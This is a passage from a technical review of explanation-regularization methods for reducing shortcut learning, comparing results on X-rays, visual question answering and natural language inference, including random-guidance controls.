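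| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The shortcuts badly hurt performance. On the view task, the unguided network's AUC was 0.20, far below chance, so it had learned to treat the view as a sign of disease. Several methods recovered some of the lost performance, but on the site task the best still scored 0.16 below the unguided network trained without the link. Without a link, most methods made no difference or reduced performance.

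Overlap did not reliably predict which networks would generalize. On the site task, ActDiff had the highest IoU by a wide margin, but the control network had a higher AUC with much less overlap. On the view task, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest IoU. When Viviano and colleagues plotted all the X-ray runs, they did not find the positive relationship they had seen with the crosses. They now doubt that attribution maps can diagnose whether a network has learned a shortcut.

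RRR's results provide little evidence about strong gradient penalties. The automatic hyperparameter search selected a λ of 0.0001 on both tasks, the smallest value allowed, so the penalty may have had almost no effect.

### Did the penalties cause the gains?

The paper's appendix gives reasons for doubt. In one check, Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller values of λ for ActDiff. On the view task, the search chose a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that even a tiny ActDiff penalty is powerful when the masks are small. A simpler explanation is that a term multiplied by 10⁻¹² has almost no effect and something else in the training improved the AUC, perhaps the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than the unguided network's.

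The researchers used the validation data to choose λ and to decide which epoch's network to keep. In the main experiments, these data had the reversed link, like the test data. In another check, the validation data had the same link as the training data, and λ was fixed at 1. Every AUC on the view task was then below 0.5. ActDiff's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.33, even though its learning rate was the same and its λ changed only from 1.6 to 1. Much of its earlier success must have come from keeping the network from an epoch that happened to do well on reversed data.

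Results on the site task were more encouraging. With ordinary validation data, the AUC was 0.64 for the unguided network, 0.74 for GradMask and 0.78 for the network trained on shuffled copies. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing settings on data from a different environment, which can be done without knowing what the shortcut is.

### A network that never saw the shortcut

Shuffling destroyed the box in all of the control network's training images, so the network could not learn that the box's side predicts the class. It counted crosses correctly at test, but its attributions still fell on the box. On the site task, its attribution maps highlighted the patients' shoulders even more than the unguided network's did, and its average AUC was the highest of all.

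Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter learned inside the mask can also respond to similar features outside it. For example, a filter that detects the edges of a cross may also respond to the edges of a box. The attribution to the box may then be accurate, because removing the box would change the output. But if the box adds about the same amount to the score whichever side it is on, the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same. An attribution outside the mask therefore does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut.

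### Are the attribution maps or the masks at fault?

These results may discredit the attribution maps rather than the idea behind ER. If Integrated Gradients measures reliance poorly, its overlap with a mask would be unrelated to generalization even if reliance on the right region were essential. To address this, Viviano and colleagues repeated the comparison with the input gradient and with occlusion, which blanks out one square of a 15 by 15 grid at a time and records how much the output changes. Occlusion is closer to a measure of reliance because it changes the image itself, but its overlap with the mask also showed no clear link to generalization on the X-rays. Occlusion is still imperfect, since it tests squares one at a time and blanked squares look unlike anything in an X-ray.

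The masks are a more likely cause. The view from which an X-ray was taken changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, and two hospitals' images can differ in ways that affect every pixel. A network that relies only on pixels inside the mask can still use these differences, just as one that relies only on a digit's pixels can still use its colour. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods can remove a shortcut inside the mask. Such shortcuts would explain why a network can have good overlap and a poor AUC, and the control network explains how poor overlap can occur with a good AUC.

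Whichever explanation is right, overlap with an expert's mask is not a reliable check on a trained network. Viviano and colleagues limit their conclusion to small medical datasets with large shifts, and the crosses show that overlap can be informative when the shortcut is in its own part of the image.

### Two methods from 2026

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, replaced the mask with a second classifier. One network predicts the label and another predicts the shortcut, such as the background of a photograph. The loss is

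L = L_label + λ₁ · L_shortcut + λ₂ · S(H_label, H_shortcut)

where H stands for a network's Grad-CAM map and S measures how similar the two maps are. The label classifier has to find evidence in places the shortcut classifier does not use. Nobody has to draw masks, but every training image needs a label for the shortcut. Training updates both networks on the whole loss, so the shortcut classifier can also reduce the similarity by looking elsewhere.

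The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds, CelebA contains faces in which hair colour is linked to gender, and Spawrious contains computer-generated dogs against changing backgrounds.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) | eX2L, absolute difference (%) | eX2L, cosine similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.7 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 85.7 |
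| CelebA | 39.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 54.9 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 64.3 |

The gap between eX2L and ordinary training overstates the effect of the map penalty. eX2L and Group DRO sampled equal numbers of images from each combination of label and shortcut, while ordinary training sampled images at random. In a preliminary comparison on Waterbirds, eX2L with cosine similarity had a worst-group validation accuracy of 85.7% with balanced sampling and 18.1% with random sampling. Medina and colleagues did not include ordinary training with balanced sampling, which would have shown the effect of the sampling alone.

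Group DRO used the same sampling, so the 12-point lead over it on Spawrious is the best evidence for the penalty. That lead is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and three of the five similarity measures did no better than Group DRO. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, the lead shrank to 2.8 points. A label and a shortcut can also share a location, which is a problem for the maps as it was for the masks Viviano and colleagues used. Medina and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the pixel-by-pixel difference on faces to this overlap.

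*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines explanation losses with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The loss encourages the network to keep the same prediction and a similar Grad-CAM map after an image is altered. The method also pulls the map towards a reference mask and trains on blends of images.

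They tested it on object photographs (VLCS) and camera-trap photographs of wildlife (Terra Incognita), with each dataset divided into four sources. The figures below are averages over the four sources, with training and test images from the same source.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Ordinary | 85.2 | 15.7 |
| VLCS | Explanation-guided adversarial | 87.2 | 62.8 |
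| Terra Incognita | Ordinary | 84.4 | 10.5 |
| Terra Incognita | Explanation-guided adversarial | 84.2 | 50.1 |

The gain under attack is very large, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Resistance to small, deliberate changes is a different property from accuracy at a new site, however, and this comparison measures only the former. Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the method helps when the background changes. If the background moves by Δ, the output changes by at most

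g · ‖Δ‖ + (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

where g is the size of the background gradient at the training image and κ limits how fast the gradient can change. The second term covers the case in which a gradient is zero at the training images and large between them. But the bound concerns input gradients, whereas the loss acts on Grad-CAM maps, so training need not make either g or κ small.

The reference mask contains no human judgement either. To avoid the cost of annotation, Chen and colleagues used a greyscale copy of each image as the mask. This rewards attribution on bright pixels, whether they belong to the animal or the sky behind it.

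## Visual question answering: random guidance works as well

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, the model can take a shortcut and answer "yellow" from the question alone. People can mark the image regions that matter, so the task seems well suited to ER. In 2019 two ER methods raised accuracy on a shifted test set by seven to ten percentage points, but a year later other researchers got the same improvement with meaningless marks.

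### A test set with reversed answer frequencies

Both methods used VQA-CPv2, where CP stands for "changing priors". It rearranges the VQAv2 dataset so that answers common in training are rare at test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The dataset's designers sorted the questions into 65 types by their opening words, grouped all examples with the same type and answer, and assigned each group at random to the training or test set. For a given question type, the answer frequencies in the two sets are roughly the inverse of each other.

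A model can therefore gain accuracy without using the image. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes/no questions in training and 30% at test. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% at test, and one that flips a coin scores 50%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports that a program that draws answers at random could beat the best published methods on some question types. VQA-CPv2 also has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours any method that reverses the training frequencies.

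### How HINT and SCR use human marks

Both methods, HINT and SCR, build on UpDn, a 2018 model. An object detector finds regions in the photograph and describes each with a list of numbers, called features. UpDn weights the regions according to the question and predicts an answer. Each region's attribution is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features.

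HINT appeared earlier in the comparison on decoy images, where its loss was a squared difference. The original version, by Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, compares rankings instead. The human marks come from an experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These attention maps cover about 6% of the data. Each region gets a human score

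s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the average human attention inside and outside the region. The loss is

L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ · L_task

where α is a region's attribution. The sum runs over all pairs in which people ranked region r higher but the model ranks r′ higher.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights gave 39.4%, which was no improvement. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between attention and the answer. When they masked image regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with attention.

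*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduced SCR, which needs only a set of important objects, not a full ranking. One part of its loss requires the correct answer to be at least as sensitive to some object in the set as to any object outside it. Another part reduces that object's influence on wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one. For example, a sink should count towards "bathroom" and not "bedroom".

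SCR reached 49.5% when the important objects came from people's written explanations and 48.5% when a program chose them by matching nouns in the question and answer. The program's sets contained a little over half of the objects in the human sets, so the small difference in scores was an early sign that careful human marking added little.

### Inverted and random marks

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, used HINT or SCR to fine-tune trained UpDn models on the examples that had human marks. They then repeated the fine-tuning with three kinds of meaningless guidance. Inverted marks replaced each region's score s with 1 − s, which rewarded the model for using regions people had ignored. Fixed random marks gave each region a random score between 0 and 1, and redrawn random marks changed these scores every epoch. The table shows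 average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Guidance | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Redrawn random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

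For both methods, every kind of guidance improved test accuracy by about the same amount. Shrestha and colleagues checked this with Welch's t-tests on the accuracies of 5,000 subsets of the test questions. Every guided model differed significantly from the unguided one, but the p-values for comparisons between kinds of guidance were all 0.3 or higher. High p-values do not prove that the kinds of guidance are equally effective, but the differences between them are at most 0.2 points, compared with gains of eight or nine points over the unguided model.

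Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human marks agreed with the other guided versions on 90–92% of questions and with the unguided model on 84%. They conclude that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways. But the three versions with meaningless marks agreed with one another more often, on 94–97% of questions. The human marks seem to have changed some answers, but with almost no net effect on accuracy.

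*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with inverted marks. HINT again scored about 47% on VQA-CPv2 with either set of marks.

### Where the improvement came from

Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. With human marks, HINT raised accuracy on these from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on counting questions and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all remaining questions. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common at test, so a model that merely answered "no" less often would show this pattern.

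The other columns of the table support this explanation. Guidance lowered training accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and it lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points on VQAv2, where the answer frequencies are the same in training and testing. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight gain on VQAv2, but they fine-tuned on the whole training set, not just the marked examples. Shrestha and colleagues argue that guidance makes the model forget the training frequencies, which helps only when those frequencies are misleading.

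To test this, they fine-tuned UpDn with a penalty that uses neither marks nor attributions:

L = BCE(p, y) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, calculated separately for each possible answer, and p is the predicted probability. The added term pushes every answer's probability towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as high as with HINT and SCR. Training accuracy was 78.0% and VQAv2 accuracy was 62.6%, so it lowered these less than HINT and SCR did.

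The formula helps explain how such a crude penalty can work. The gradient of the added term with respect to an answer's raw score is λp, so the penalty pushes hardest on answers to which the model already gives high probability, such as "no". However, the penalty would not change which answer the model ranks first if a flexible enough network were trained to the minimum. If an answer is correct for a share q of examples that the model cannot distinguish, the loss is lowest at p = q/(1 + λ), which shrinks every answer's probability by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from the course of training or the limits of the network. Shrestha and colleagues used the model from the eighth epoch, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that the stopping point has a very large effect on yes/no accuracy.

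### What the control establishes

These experiments show that HINT's and SCR's gain in overall accuracy under the VQA-CPv2 shift does not depend on the content of the guidance. Human guidance may still have some effect on a model, and other ER methods may give different results.

The human marks did improve the attributions somewhat. The rank correlation between HINT's region scores and people's was 0.10 with human marks, 0.05–0.06 with random ones and 0.01 without guidance. Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as properly grounded if its highest-attribution region was among the three that people considered most relevant. By this standard, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded, even with human marks. With 36 regions, the number Wu and Mooney used, a randomly chosen region would meet the standard about 8% of the time.

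Human and random marks led to similar overall accuracy, but the results differed by question type. On yes/no questions, SCR scored 70.3% with human marks and 74.7% with random ones. On questions that were neither yes/no nor counting, it scored 48.0% with human marks and 45.1% with random ones. Human marks may have protected accuracy on the questions that depend most on the photograph, but the significance tests covered only overall accuracy.

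The random-mask control is most informative when it includes several kinds of meaningless guidance. Inverted marks keep the structure of the human marks but still depend on where people looked. Fixed random marks contain no information about the image, but a model could memorize them. Redrawing the random marks every epoch prevents this. If all three kinds work as well as the human marks, the content of the guidance cannot explain the gain.

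If human guidance beats the control, the reason may be that meaningless guidance harmed the control model. Human guidance should therefore also beat an unguided model. Researchers should tune λ separately for the control, since the best value for human marks may be far too strong for random ones. The outcome can also depend on the method. On decoy digits, arbitrary masks preserved almost all of CDEP's gain but little of the gradient penalty's.

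### VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, designed a method that does depend on the content of the guidance. VisFIS, short for visual feature importance supervision, adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

- *Sufficiency* trains the model to answer correctly when only the marked regions remain.
- *Uncertainty* trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when only unmarked regions remain.
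- *Invariance* penalizes the input gradients of unmarked regions.
- *Alignment* rewards similarity between the input gradients and the human scores.

Ying and colleagues removed a region by replacing all its features with −1. Only the invariance and alignment terms use attributions, while the other two train the model on edited inputs.

Ying and colleagues tested UpDn on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks. GQA-101k has questions generated from annotated photographs. VQA-HAT has questions written by people and includes the attention maps that HINT used. The main VQA-HAT results leave out yes/no and counting questions. To create a shift, they grouped questions by their opening words and put 80% of each group in one set and 20% in the other. They chose all settings on ID data. Each table cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy, in percent.

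| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA-101k | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Unguided, random regions removed | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

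VisFIS beat the better unguided model in each column by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points on OOD data and by 1.1, 3.0 and 0.8 points on ID data. The ID gains matter because a method that only made the model forget the training frequencies would lose accuracy on ID data, as HINT and SCR did on VQAv2. With random marks, VisFIS did worse than no guidance in every case. On LXMERT, a larger transformer model, VisFIS improved CLEVR-XAI accuracy by only 0.5 points ID and 1.1 points OOD.

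On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues also replaced the human marks with random ones for one term at a time. OOD accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random marks for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. For invariance, it rose slightly to 44.2%. Invariance is the term most like the original gradient penalty, and using random instead of human marks for it made no measurable difference here.

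The large drop for sufficiency is partly because fixed random marks harm the model, which often has to answer a question with the relevant object missing in the same way throughout training. In a fairer comparison, using sufficiency alone, keeping the regions people marked gave 40.9% and removing fresh random regions each time gave 39.1%, so the human marks added about 1.8 points.

### When plausible attributions go with correct answers

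Ying and colleagues then asked whether the model answers better when its attributions match the human marks. They distinguished this match, called plausibility, from faithfulness, which is how well an attribution describes what the model uses. To measure faithfulness, they kept or removed the regions with the highest attributions and recorded the change in the model's confidence.

Across four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, plausibility was linked to accuracy only when the attribution was also faithful. For highly faithful attributions, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest plausibility to about 90% at the highest. For unfaithful ones, plausibility and accuracy were almost unrelated.

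Ying and colleagues suggest that guidance improves accuracy by making faithful attributions more plausible. They acknowledge that the trend may not be causal, since easier questions, for instance, could produce both better attributions and more correct answers. The averages for whole models also fit this account poorly, because a high average match with human marks is not what made VisFIS better. VisFIS had lower average plausibility than the unguided model, with a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29. Alignment alone raised plausibility to 0.37 but was less accurate than VisFIS.

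### Why the outcomes differ

The two studies agree about HINT and SCR, since neither method significantly outperformed the unguided models in Ying and colleagues' tests. The remaining questions are why the large gains from HINT and SCR disappeared and why VisFIS could use the human marks.

The type of shift is a likely reason for the lost gains. VQA-CPv2 nearly reverses the answer frequencies between training and test, so relying less on the training frequencies improves test accuracy, whereas the 80/20 split leaves part of each group in both sets. Ying and colleagues also chose their settings without OOD data. Leaving out yes/no questions cannot fully explain the lost gains, because when they included all question types on VQA-HAT, OOD accuracy was 39.0% without guidance, 38.0% with HINT and 40.5% with VisFIS.

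VisFIS also had better conditions for learning from the marks. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned trained models on the small annotated part of the data (9% for HINT). Ying and colleagues trained UpDn from the start with guidance on almost every example, and CLEVR-XAI's masks were exact. Unlike HINT and SCR, VisFIS trains on edited images, which helped but was not essential. On CLEVR-XAI, alignment alone, without the terms that use edited images, raised OOD accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, and all four terms raised it to 43.8%. Neither study compared guidance from the start with guidance added after training, so the effect of that difference is unknown.

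### When the relevant object is missing from the input

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, retested HINT, SCR and VisFIS and found a problem with the input, which comes from object detectors that miss or mislabel many objects. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of training questions had correct features for every relevant object. For the rest, guidance could reward the model for using a region that lacked the necessary information.

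They therefore trained some models on corrected features, adding missing objects and replacing wrong names. They left the detector's errors in place for all test images. The table shows UpDn's OOD accuracy on a larger GQA split.

| Guidance | Detected features in training (%) | Corrected features in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| HINT | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| SCR | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| VisFIS | 44.1 | 48.7 |

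With ordinary features, VisFIS gained less than one point and the other two methods lost accuracy. All three improved with corrected features, VisFIS by 3.3 points. For LXMERT with ordinary features, VisFIS lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 47.4%. On a split of VQA-HAT, corrected features did not consistently help, and VisFIS did not improve average OOD accuracy with either kind of feature. Reich and Schultz did not include random marks, so the gains on GQA do not show how much the content of the guidance contributed.

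*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) tested whether the usual OOD datasets require a model to use the image properly. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 14% of questions correctly while relying on the relevant objects and 36% without relying on them, so a higher score on such a test is weak evidence of better grounding.

They built a stricter test by editing the input. If the answer was "cat", they replaced the cat's features with those of a dog or a bird and expected the answer to change accordingly. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% on the original inputs but 16.3% on the edited ones. Training on corrected features, without an ER loss, raised accuracy on the edited inputs to 64.4%.

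## Natural language inference: highlighted words and written explanations

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they relate. If the premise is "A dog is running across a field", then "An animal is running" must be true (entailment), "A dog is asleep" cannot be true (contradiction), and "A dog is chasing a ball" may or may not be true (neutral). As in visual question answering, a model can often infer the answer from only half of the input, in this case the hypothesis.

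Human guidance for NLI comes in two forms. Highlighted words can serve as attribution targets, which is ER in the strict sense. Written explanations are text that the model learns to produce, and they don't directly constrain which parts of the input it uses.

### How the shortcuts arose

Much NLI research uses SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its designers showed crowd workers an image caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, which covers more genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets. Hypothesis-only models also did better than always choosing the most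 common label on six of ten NLI datasets, according to earlier work cited in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

The cues come from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral pairs they added adjectives or reasons. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer.

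Word overlap is a shortcut that involves both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) found that high overlap was more strongly associated with a label than any single word was.

Researchers have built several test sets around these weaknesses:

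- *SNLI-hard* contains the SNLI test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. One strong model of the time scored 72.7% on these and 93.4% on the rest. The hard pairs may still contain other shortcuts.
- *HANS* uses sentence templates in which overlap is misleading. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer". Guessing scores 50%.
- *ANLI* contains examples that people wrote to fool existing models. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a model trained on this dataset scored about 43% on the two hardest parts, and a hypothesis-only version scored about 42%.

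### The e-SNLI annotations

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to highlight the words essential for each SNLI label and then write an explanation using at least half of those words. They collected one explanation for every training pair and estimated from a sample that about 10% were wrong.

Workers had to highlight at least one premise word for entailment pairs and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A model trained to match the highlights exactly would learn to ignore the premise in neutral pairs, about a third of the examples, which could strengthen the hypothesis-only shortcut.

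### Turning highlights into attention targets

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used both kinds of annotation to guide attention in BERT, a transformer with 109 million parameters. BERT's classifier uses the final representation of a special token at the start of the input. Each layer has 12 attention heads, each with its own attention weights.

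Let e_i be 1 if a person highlighted token i, or if it belongs to a word in the written explanation, and 0 otherwise. (Common function words count only if someone highlighted them.) The target for token i is

d_i = e_i / Σ_k e_k

and the loss is

L = L_NLI + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

where a_hi is the special token's attention to token i in head h, and H is the number of guided heads.

In one example from the dataset, the premise describes a dog swimming and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The explanation is that a dog cannot sleep while he swims. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, so four tokens match the explanation, and each gets a target of 0.25. A head that spread its attention evenly over 16 tokens would have a penalty of 0.19. A uniform guess over the three labels has a cross-entropy of 1.10, so the guidance is fairly weak at λ = 1, the value Stacey and colleagues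 chose for BERT.

They averaged the targets from the highlights and the written explanations. When people had highlighted only hypothesis words, they used the written explanation alone, which avoids the problem with neutral pairs. Guiding the final layer worked better than guiding earlier ones. To choose the heads, they guided each one separately and ranked them by the resulting accuracy. Guiding the best three worked better than guiding all 12.

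### Small gains that depend on the content

The table shows average accuracy over 25 random seeds for the unguided and guided models. In the shuffled control, the targets were in random order within each sentence. The MNLI figures are averages over two test sets.

| Test set | Unguided (%) | Human targets (%) | Shuffled targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
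| MNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

Human targets raised accuracy by 0.40 points on SNLI, 0.79 on SNLI-hard and 0.88 on MNLI. These gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 10⁻⁸ for SNLI and SNLI-hard. The 1.59-point gain on HANS is less certain because it is no longer significant after correcting for testing seven datasets. On ANLI, both models did slightly worse than guessing among three labels, so comparing their scores there is not very informative.

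The model trained with human targets outperformed both the unguided model and the shuffled control, so the content of the guidance mattered. In visual question answering, HINT and SCR did not outperform both. The human targets also raised in-distribution accuracy, as VisFIS did, so forgetting patterns in the training labels cannot explain the gain.

Whether the guidance reduced reliance on shortcuts is less clear. It removed about 4% of the errors on both SNLI-hard and the full test set. The accuracy gain was larger on SNLI-hard because the unguided model's error rate is twice as high there, so the gain does not clearly support Stacey and colleagues' interpretation that human explanations help most on the hardest examples. The MNLI gain does not settle the question either, since MNLI's hypotheses come from the same writing procedure as SNLI's and negation is a sign of contradiction in both.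 The guided model remained close to chance on HANS, the test where a known shortcut clearly fails.

With DeBERTa, a stronger model, guidance raised SNLI accuracy from 92.59% to 92.69%. That was the best published result in 2021, but a gain of 0.1 points has little practical value.

### Only attention was checked

The paper analyzes what the guided model uses only by looking at attention, the same attribution that was guided. In the unguided model, 23% of the special token's final-layer attention went to the premise and the separator after it. Guiding all 12 heads raised this to 51%. Attention also moved from punctuation and function words to nouns and verbs.

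Stacey and colleagues measured plausibility by applying a threshold to the attention weights of the guided heads to predict which words people had highlighted. The F1 score for hypothesis words rose from 49.8 to 69.1. The LIME scores they list alongside their own come from another paper's model. They did not apply LIME, gradients or any other held-out attribution method to their own models.

Guiding three heads in the final layer also raised the premise's share of attention in the layer before it from 31% to 55%, although that layer received no direct guidance. This shows that the guidance changed earlier processing, but attention in that layer still does not measure how much the premise affects the answer. In sentiment classifiers, attention became more plausible only where training had guided it.

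Stacey and colleagues suggest that greater attention to the premise may explain the improvement on SNLI-hard. Their shuffled control makes this less likely, because accuracy on SNLI-hard fell even though shuffling within each sentence keeps the total target attention on the premise the same. Attending to the right words within each sentence seems to matter more than dividing attention evenly between the sentences. Replacing each premise with an unrelated one and counting how often the model's answer changes would test reliance on the premise more directly.

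### Selecting the evidence before predicting

A select-then-predict model has two networks. The selector chooses some of the words or sentences in the input, and the predictor receives only those. The omitted text can still influence what the selector chooses.

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether such models ignore distracting text. One of their five tasks, FEVER, is similar to SNLI in that the model predicts whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. At test time, they added a misleading sentence to the start or end of each passage. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the added sentence stated that Jason Bourne was unmarried, which does not affect the correct answer.

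The table gives scores before and after this change for the three tasks with human rationales. The scores are accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC, and F1 for SQuAD. MultiRC and SQuAD are question-answering tasks.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Whole text, human rationales | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Select-then-predict | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
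| Select-then-predict, human rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Selection reduced the drops in score caused by distracting text, but training the selector on human rationales made them larger again, mostly because it raised scores on the original inputs. With distracting text, the select-then-predict models trained with and without human rationales performed about equally well.

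This is because, when the misleading sentence came first on FEVER, the selector trained on human rationales included the correct evidence more often than the one trained without them (88% of cases versus 66%), but also included the misleading sentence more often (88% versus 56%). The sentences people mark as evidence usually share words with the claim, and so does the misleading sentence, which is probably why it was selected. The selector trained on human rationales also matched those rationales better on unaltered passages, so plausibility did not predict robustness.

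Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalizing the selector for choosing them. For the model with human rationales, this reduced the FEVER drop from 8.8 points to 3.9, and the selector chose the misleading sentence in only 30% of cases. Although the sentences inserted in training were unrelated to the claims, the selector still learned to avoid sentences written to resemble the claims.

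Selection can also make a model more vulnerable to misleading text. When the task was to judge cleanliness from hotel reviews, the misleading sentence lowered the select-then-predict model's score by 35 points and the whole-text model's by 20. The selector picked the adjective "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, even when the sentence described a car. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found that inserted text could change the selected words without changing the prediction.

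### What a written explanation can and cannot do

Writing a correct explanation usually requires both the premise and the hypothesis. When Camburu and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models, one predicted 66 of 100 labels correctly, but another wrote only about 7 correct explanations. This suggests that learning to explain could push a model away from the hypothesis-only shortcut.

A model trained to produce both a label and an explanation can still choose the label from a cue in the hypothesis and use the premise only for the explanation. Camburu and colleagues trained such a model, and its SNLI accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for a model trained only on labels.

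The order in which the model generates the label and the explanation also matters. The label can depend on an explanation that comes before it, but an explanation that comes after the label can affect accuracy only through what the model learned in training. The loss does not penalize the use of any part of the input in either case.

### Planted cues

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, ran the closest text counterpart to a decoy benchmark. They trained the 2020 language model GPT-3 to write an explanation and then a label. They selected 1,000 training examples in which a cue matched the label perfectly, rather than inserting a decoy. For the tense cue, the first verb was in the present tense in every positive example and in no negative example. The other cues were input length, a plural first noun, and membership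 in a cluster of similar texts found by a program. The test data kept their natural mix of cues and labels.

These cues resemble the colour of the digits in ColorMNIST, because there is no separate set of words to mask. The table shows accuracy without a planted cue, then average accuracy over the four cues, and finally the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue. Each cell gives the result with labels alone, then with explanations.

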